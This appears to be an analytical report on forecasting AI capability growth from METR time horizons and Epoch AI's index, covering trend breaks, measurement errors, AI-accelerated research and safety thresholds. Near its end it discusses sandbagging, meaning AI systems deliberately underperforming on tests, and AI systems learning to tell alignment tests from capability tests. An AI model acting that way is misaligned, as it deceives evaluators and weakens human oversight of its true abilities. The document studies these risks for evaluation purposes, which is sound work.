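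Epoch AI's index has a similar problem, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier version of the index but is slightly behind in the later one. A revision of a point or so is small compared with several years' growth, but it is a sizeable part of a half-year's change.

Comparing different measures is the best way to tell whether capability growth itself changed, and both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons show it speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that growth in its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gave the rates for its index as about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. Two series built from different tests are unlikely to speed up in the same year by chance. However, the breaks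 are six months apart, and the percentage increase in the growth rate was roughly twice as large for Epoch AI's index as for METR's horizons.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of faster growth, but a single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. WeirdML allows an AI system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a test could easily miss a change in the growth rate.

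### What causes breaks

The break in 2024 probably came from a change in training methods. Within a few months, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, build systems that write out their reasoning, and let systems use more computing power when answering. Because these changes happened together, Epoch AI cannot separate their effects.

A new method that raises growth only temporarily can still shift the capability curve permanently. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again, but calculates that two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. If growth then returned to its old rate, the curve would run parallel to the old line, about two years ahead of it. An evaluator who correctly predicted the slowdown but expected the curve to fall back to the old line would underestimate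 horizons by a factor of about ten.

Computing power is a more predictable source of breaks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on it is growing about fourfold a year. Such growth cannot continue for long. *METR Time Horizons* argues that keeping up the pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Outsiders can see this kind of break coming because chip orders and data centres take time and companies announce many of them. The effect on capabilities is harder to predict than the date.

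Developers can also change the shape of a capability curve by training models for the skills it measures. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's comparison mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

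Even within checkable work, a growth rate can change because developers shifted their attention from one subject to another, with no change in the overall pace of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The remaining cause is AI that speeds up AI research, and the main evidence for it comes from inside one company. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had grown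 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Specification error is visible in this estimate too. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval. Including other developers' AI systems lowered the figure to 1.4. According to METR, this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other developers tune their systems more closely to benchmarks.

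The public scores are consistent with a modest speed-up or none. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14.8 points a year from the end of February 2024 to early October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then until June 2026. The second rate is 1.2 times the first, but it is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so the rate may not have changed.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

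Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure may now be about ten.

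On this argument, as ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Progress accelerates if that contribution grows faster than needed and slows if it stalls. A constant growth rate would therefore require AI's growing contribution to keep offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra expects acceleration by default.

### Breaks that depend on the projection

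AI-assisted research differs from the other causes because the growth rate then depends on the level of the curve itself. Let x(t) be the logarithm of the horizon in period t. If growth is steady,

x(t + 1) = x(t) + g + noise

and the changes in x vary around g. Differencing gives a stationary series, as it roughly does for share prices. If more capable AI systems speed up progress, a simple version is

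x(t + 1) = φx(t) + g + noise

with φ above 1. Ignoring the noise, each change is then φ times the one before. If φ is 1.1 and a period is half a year, growth rises by 10% every six months. Differencing a second time doesn't help, because the changes in the changes also grow by a factor of φ. No amount of differencing makes the series stationary, so the evaluator has to model how growth depends on the level. The AI Futures Project's parameter d, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, is one attempt.

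Other causes depend on the curve less directly. Investors pay for computing power partly because they expect AI systems to improve, so a disappointing year could slow the growth of computing power and then of capabilities. Investors and journalists now watch METR's horizon closely, which gives developers more reason to train for it. New training methods depend on the curve least, since their discovery is not tied to a particular horizon.

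A projection can also change the outcome it predicts. If a developer delays training because a projection gives an early crossing date, as a safety policy might require, the crossing comes later and the projection looks like a false alarm in a backtest. A fair backtest would have to record such delays and estimate whether the crossing would have come on time without them.

### Seven periods in the options market

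Financial data also have breaks. The 2020 paper on option models uses daily data from 1996 to 2017 and divides them wherever a statistical method detects an abrupt change in implied volatility, the size of future price movements that option prices suggest. Average implied volatility was between 12% and 16% a year in three of the seven resulting periods, between 20% and 23% in another three, and 45% in the period from September 2008 to May 2009.

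Every model had substantial model risk during those months of 2008 and 2009. The ranking of models also changed from period to period. The model without jumps had a large specification risk in turbulent markets but did very well in 2017, when the index rose with few big swings. Specification risk spiked that year for the models with jumps. One of the jump models did well in turbulent periods and badly in calm ones. A bank that chose its model based on one period could easily have had the wrong one in the next.

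The paper also tested whether eight market variables could predict each risk a day ahead. For all six models, the variables explained more of the variation in estimation risk (56% to 80%, depending on the model) than in specification risk (14% to 62%). With the other variables held fixed, higher implied volatility went with lower estimation risk for every model and higher specification risk for five of the six. So in turbulent markets, the models' ranges tended to be narrower even though their form was more often wrong.

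A bank is better placed than an AI evaluator. Calm and turbulent markets recur, so a bank can learn about the next turbulent period from earlier ones. Most of the paper's models also allow volatility to vary and assume that it drifts back towards a long-run average. At the speeds the paper estimates, half of a disturbance disappears within about five to nine weeks. These models assume that the way volatility changes stays the same over time, which restores a kind of stationarity.

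Nobody knows of a comparable average for capability growth. *METR Time Horizons* assumes one when it forecasts a return to seven-month doublings, but it supports the forecast with an argument about computing budgets. Growth has not yet sped up and fallen back often enough for anyone to measure how strongly it returns to an average.

### What the repairs cost

Analysts have several standard ways to deal with a series that is not stationary. The table shows a small trial of two of them on Epoch AI's index. Both use only record-setting AI systems released by June 2026 to project the record for November 2026 and for a year later. The ranges are 95% prediction intervals from textbook formulas. Epoch AI did not make any of the projections.

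| Method | Systems | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line since March 2023 | 18 | 167 ± 8 | 180 ± 9 |
| Line since September 2024 | 13 | 168 ± 3 | 182 ± 4 |
| Line since October 2025 | 7 | 171 ± 3 | 189 ± 6 |
| Differences since September 2024 | 13 | 169 ± 7 | 184 ± 16 |

The record in late 2026 was 174, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed those two AI systems at the top of the index. The line fitted to data since September 2024 fits that data well and has the narrowest range, but it missed by six points after only five months.

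Some of that miss may come from changes to the scale. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so a revision can stretch the scale above that point. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 in Epoch AI's table to 162 in Lee's article, which increased its distance above 150 by about 8%. If the scale had stretched by 14%, correcting for that would bring 174 back to the edge of the line's range.

Shortening the window brings the projection closer to 174, because growth since October 2025 has been faster, but it also makes the estimated growth rate less certain. With seven systems, the 95% margin on the slope is 3.4 points a year, compared with 1.4 for thirteen. In general, if AI systems come out at regular intervals and scatter equally around the line, halving the window multiplies the standard error of the slope by about 2.8. Having half the data accounts for a factor of 1.4, and covering half the time span accounts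 for a factor of 2. The larger error matters more the further ahead the evaluator projects, as the last column shows.

A longer window is not a safe alternative. The line fitted to data since March 2023 cuts across the bend in 2024, and the formula treats the resulting poor fit, which is specification error, as random scatter. This widens the range just enough to reach 174.

Differencing is also more robust because it starts from the latest record and treats every surprise as permanent. A straight line puts the next record near the line, however far the latest one was from it. The value 174 is well within the range from differencing, but that range also extends below the existing record, which cannot fall.

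The method also makes poor use of the data. The average of a series of changes is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them, so the values in between don't affect the estimated growth rate. Noise is an even bigger problem for time horizons. If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the change between two systems is uncertain by about 1.4 doublings, or five months of growth at the current rate.

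A break term lets a curve's slope change at some date without discarding the earlier data. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison tested eight curves, including one that could bend once, at a date estimated from the data, and another that fitted separate lines to reasoning systems and other systems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the test. The separate lines did best across the three measures that had sped up, with reasoning systems starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other systems. But several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate precisely.

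Under the single-break explanation, the growth rate stays constant after the break, while under the smooth-curve explanation it keeps rising. Fitting separate lines also takes four parameters, compared with two for a single line, and the earliest fits in Epoch AI's test had as few as four or five observations. Using separate lines therefore removes one specification error, the assumption of constant growth, but increases estimation error.

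A break term also doesn't help with the next break until some time after that break has happened. Suppose the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. After 3.6 months, the horizon has quadrupled, while under the old projection it would have doubled. Only then does this twofold gap equal METR's usual uncertainty about a single AI system.

Regime models are designed to anticipate breaks. They treat growth as switching at random between a few rates, and they estimate how often it switches. That frequency is hard to estimate from only a few switches. Suppose the record since 2019 contains two breaks, one in 2024 and one in late 2025. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, the best estimate is a 25% chance of at least one in the next year, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 64%. The interval is only somewhat narrower for the option data, where six switches in 22 years give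 roughly 10% to 45%.

This uncertainty barely changes the average crossing date but has a large effect on the early tail. The next table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which puts a one-month horizon 9.5 months away. The only source of error it includes is a single possible break that doubles the growth rate.

| Chance of a break within a year | Average wait | Average of the earliest 5% |
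|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 3% | 9.4 months | 8.2 months |
| 25% | 9.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 64% | 8.0 months | 4.9 months |

Raising the probability of a trend break from zero to 25% makes the average crossing date half a month earlier, but the tail average more than four months earlier. A projection that excludes trend breaks, as METR's six-month bound did, can therefore be nearly right on average and still omit most of the risk. Including possible slowdowns would make the average later without changing the tail much, because the earliest crossings come from scenarios where growth speeds up.

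Once the chance of a break is about 25%, a more precise figure adds little. Raising it to 64% moves the tail by less than half a month, because even at 25% the earliest 5% of cases are all breaks that come almost immediately. The size of the break matters more. If growth tripled instead of doubling, the tail average at 25% would fall from 5.3 months to about 3.9. An evaluator has at most two past breaks from which to estimate that size, and estimates for them range from 1.1 to about three times the earlier rate.

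## Errors that every rival curve shares

A break in the trend eventually shows up as a gap between projected and measured horizons, but an error in the measurements may never show up. Analysts fit the line, the quadratic and the power law to the same horizons. If those horizons are all twice as long as they should be, all three curves are wrong in the same direction, and the spread between them does not reveal the error.

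Suppose the crossing dates from n curves each have an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two curves have correlation ρ. Then, on average,

variance between the curves = s²(1 − ρ)

variance of the error in their mean = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With four curves and a correlation of 0.8, the dates scatter with a standard deviation of 0.45s, but the error in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.92s, about twice as large. With a hundred curves, the standard deviation of the error in the mean would still be 0.90s. A higher correlation makes the curves agree more closely and their mean less accurate.

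Agreement with other benchmarks supports a trend only if those benchmarks have different errors. METR has found similar trends in several domains, but a critic in Transformer, an AI news publication, replied that many of the task lengths in those domains are annotators' guesses, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's original ones, and that developers train hard for all of them. The first complaint does not apply to Epoch AI's index, which uses no human times and whose growth also sped up in 2024. The complaint about training could apply to both METR's results and the index.

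The wait until a crossing depends on the ratio of the threshold to today's horizon, so measuring every horizon too long by a factor of k has the same effect as setting the threshold too low by a factor of k. Either error means the true crossing comes log₂ k doublings later than projected. The delay in months depends on the curve. For horizons between one month and 125 years, the line in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* takes 4.4 months per doubling and the quadratic averages 2.4, so a tenfold error moves the crossing by about 15 months on the line and eight on the quadratic.

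### Human times that are all too long or too short

Errors in the human times partly cancel across tasks if they are random, but not if they all run in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's testers were that much slower than the people a forecaster has in mind, a 27-hour horizon would be about 12 hours for those people. An error of this size moves a crossing date by 4.3 months at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

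Some of this is a matter of definition. METR notes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make its measured task lengths about 25% longer. It also notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers. A forecast about automating research at an AI company should arguably use the speed of that company's staff, which would shorten every horizon.

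An error of the same proportion for every task does not change the growth rate. An error that increases with task length does change it, but METR expects the effect to be small because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the error grew evenly to a factor of 2.3 over that range, it would change the growth rate by only 9%.

However, Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so the error could be concentrated there. Suppose METR overestimates the length of the longest tasks by a factor of 2.3 and gets the short ones right. Then it would measure three doublings from two hours to 16 hours when there were really 1.8, and the measured growth rate over that stretch would be too high by two-thirds. The horizons would seem to accelerate, which would give an analyst a false reason to favour the quadratic and the power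 law.

### Ability that the test does not draw out

An AI system's score depends on the software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's software but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. An evaluator who used only Codex would have underestimated this horizon by a factor of more than 2.7. METR doubted that other software would change its conclusions, but testing two alternatives cannot rule out that a third would produce a higher score.

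Faulty tasks also make models look less capable than they are. METR identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something its software didn't provide. Removing them raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's by the same proportion. A shared rise barely affects the trend, but every curve fitted to the original results would put the crossing date about a third of a doubling time too late.

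A third possibility is sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately performs below its ability. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the system's written reasoning but called its evidence weak. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these assurances.

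METR's *Notes* describes an experiment in which, by November 2026, recent AI systems were increasingly able to tell 19 alignment tests from 36 capability tests. An AI system that recognises a capability test could hold back on it, although the experiment doesn't show that any system did. If newer systems held back more than older ones, the measured trend would be too flat, and even the accelerating curves would give dates that are too late.

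### From benchmark tasks to real work

Benchmarks can also make AI systems look more capable than they are. In its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark horizons as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. It had seen AI systems solve hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In early 2025, when the best systems had horizons of about an hour, METR's trial found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source developers using AI, even on short tasks.

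In another study, METR asked the maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Rejections at that rate can greatly shorten a horizon. If half of all passing solutions are unusable, an AI system has to pass the tests every time to succeed at half of the real tasks, so its real 50% horizon is only as long as the tasks whose tests it almost never fails.

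The gap also varies with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 report found AI systems weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success is slow to confirm in some research work, such as choosing a new direction. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured may not extend to work that is hard to check.

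Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap for AI research. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the AI systems in use at OpenAI and Google from their scores on Epoch AI's index, then compared them with horizons based on the companies' internal data. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI system available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

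OpenAI's data come from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two task lengths in the first two rows of the table. The horizons below them come from METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, and are not OpenAI's or Naam's figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
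|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the OpenAI side of the comparison is about right, although extrapolating from two success rates to such short tasks is questionable.

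Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. The table also shows slow growth at 80%, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, and the gap widened much more slowly at 50% than at 80%. Success improved more on the longer tasks (in log-odds), which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon, as also happens with METR's own two-parameter fits.

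Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. These findings are consistent with a short internal horizon but too general to confirm a ratio of 41.

The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker because Naam converted its figures from another index instead of using measured horizons. In November METR's longest measured horizon was 27 hours at 50% success. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was less than a fifth as long. The same proportion would reduce 27 hours to about five, which is 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, not 133 times. METR's newer tasks may be harder for their length, which could explain part of the difference, but the ratios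 of 33 and 41 are more credible than the larger ones.

They still compare different things. OpenAI counts a success only when nobody intervened, and it estimates the human effort each task would take. METR's tasks need no prior knowledge of a codebase, while OpenAI's researchers work on code they know. The mix of work also matters, since OpenAI's estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves AI systems to users.

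Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 58% and 44%, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about 12.

Researchers also change the tasks they give agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that agents are taking on increasingly complex tasks. If tasks of a given length become harder, internal horizons will grow more slowly than ability.

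A ratio of 33 between horizons makes the difference in success rates sound more extreme than it is, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If Naam used the same 12 minutes for both comparisons, the benchmark-based horizon was 6.6 hours, so the predicted success rate on tasks of that length was 80%. OpenAI's estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. That difference is still too large for impossible tasks alone to explain.

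### Turning a written threshold into a number

Even a perfect measure of real-world ability would not determine which level is dangerous. In 2025, METR judged that a horizon under 20 hours was below its danger level. It started from a danger described in words, a tenfold speed-up of AI research. METR reasoned that this would require almost complete automation of engineering, because checking and correcting AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. An AI system with a 20-hour horizon would probably fail a fifth of five-hour tasks, which METR considered too unreliable to leave unsupervised.

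The argument explains why 20 hours is probably safe, but it doesn't locate the point where danger begins. The AI Futures Project's threshold for an automated coder is 125 years of work, which is about 12,500 times as long, or 13.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, getting from one threshold to the other takes 49 months. By comparison, the line and the quadratic are 31 months apart at the further threshold. If the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between these two on a logarithmic scale, this uncertainty alone gives the crossing date a standard deviation of 14 months, compared with 17 months from the parameters and the choice of curve together.

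METR had also allowed for the gap between benchmarks and real work when it called a 20-hour horizon safe. An evaluator who divided measured horizons by 33 and still compared them with 20 hours would count that gap twice.

Horizons have since passed 20 hours, but the evidence is mixed on whether AI has produced the speed-up that METR was worried about. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally say AI multiplies their labour by about 12, close to her own estimate of ten. If they are right, Anthropic has reached that speed-up while horizons are still far below 125 years. But Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and Google's finding for its own research is evidence against a speed-up that large.

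The meaning of very long horizons is unclear. METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a person. This can't be determined from METR's data, because none of its tasks involve working with people over time.

Anthropic's current safety policy, in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research. To turn this threshold into a number on a curve, an evaluator has to choose a measure of capability, a baseline period and a recent period, and then decide how much of the acceleration AI caused.

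METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached 2. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. It is harder to tell whether AI is the cause. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

The choice of baseline can change how large a speed-up appears. On Epoch AI's index, the public record has risen 1.2 times as fast since October 2025 as it did just before then, but 2.3 times as fast as it did before the break in 2024. The word "fastest" fits the first comparison better, as long as AI was not yet contributing much by 2025.

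This threshold also concerns the growth rate, not the level of ability. A straight line on the logarithmic chart never reaches it, because the line's growth rate is constant. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, the growth rate has doubled once dⁿ, where n is the number of doublings, falls to one half. Starting from 4.3 months per doubling, that takes 27 months if d is 0.92 and 14 months if d is 0.85. Specification error is therefore much larger here than for a fixed horizon, because one of the rival curves never reaches the threshold.

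Leaving the success rate out of a milestone's definition causes a different problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If a few days means 24 working hours, extending the curve fitted to OpenAI's October success rates gives a 17% chance of success at that length. The announcement is compatible with this estimate, because a system that succeeds at one in six such tasks can still carry out some of them. If the definition had required a 50% success rate, OpenAI would have been 3.4 doublings short, or about 17 months at the pace in its own data.

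### A third entry

The gap between benchmarks and real work, like hidden ability, creates what finance calls identification risk, in which models that fit the data equally well imply different losses. In one model, real horizons might equal benchmark horizons, and in another they might be 33 times shorter. Both would fit METR's results equally well, because those results contain only benchmark tasks.

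Kerkhof and colleagues propose including both models and holding a reserve for the worse one. For a safety margin, the worse model is usually the one with the earlier crossing, so a model in which AI systems hide some of their ability would lengthen the margin, while one in which benchmarks overstate their ability would not. Other data, such as records of internal use, productivity trials and tests with better software, can also settle some of these disputes.

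Identification risk does not include uncertainty about where the threshold lies. An option contract specifies what the bank has to pay, so the bank knows what counts as a loss even when it cannot predict one. An evaluator who doesn't know which horizon is dangerous has no equivalent definition of a loss, and more accurate horizon estimates would not provide one.

The scale may also be at fault. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may show which of two AI systems is better without showing by how much. If so, the data cannot show whether progress is accelerating, and the shape of every fitted curve depends partly on how the axis is spaced. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that METR's axis has this problem too. They treat it as a question of construct validity, which is whether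 a measurement captures what people use it to judge.

An evaluation report should therefore have a third entry, beside estimation error and specification error, for the errors that all the rival curves share. Much of this entry can be quantified. The table converts the shared errors into delays at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Shared error | Factor | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Seven faulty tasks | 1.28 | 1.3 months earlier |
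| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4.3 months earlier or later |
| OpenAI's internal work instead of benchmarks (80% success) | 33 | 18 months later |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 months later |
| Threshold at 125 years instead of 20 hours | 12,500 | 49 months later |

An evaluator should not add these up or combine them into a variance. They overlap, because faulty tasks and badly chosen software can make AI systems look worse in real work as well as in tests. They are also relevant to different questions, since the row for computer use matters only if the danger depends on that skill. Showing the projected date with and without each correction that applies is more useful.

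Nobody has a numerical estimate for sandbagging or for future kinds of work, so the entry has to be in words. An open-ended warning is easy to ignore, and an evaluator could use it to defend almost any date. Both are less likely if the report gives the direction of each error and names a measurement that would reveal its size. For hidden ability, a team with better software and permission to train the system on similar tasks could repeat the test. For the longest tasks, engineers at AI companies could make timed attempts.
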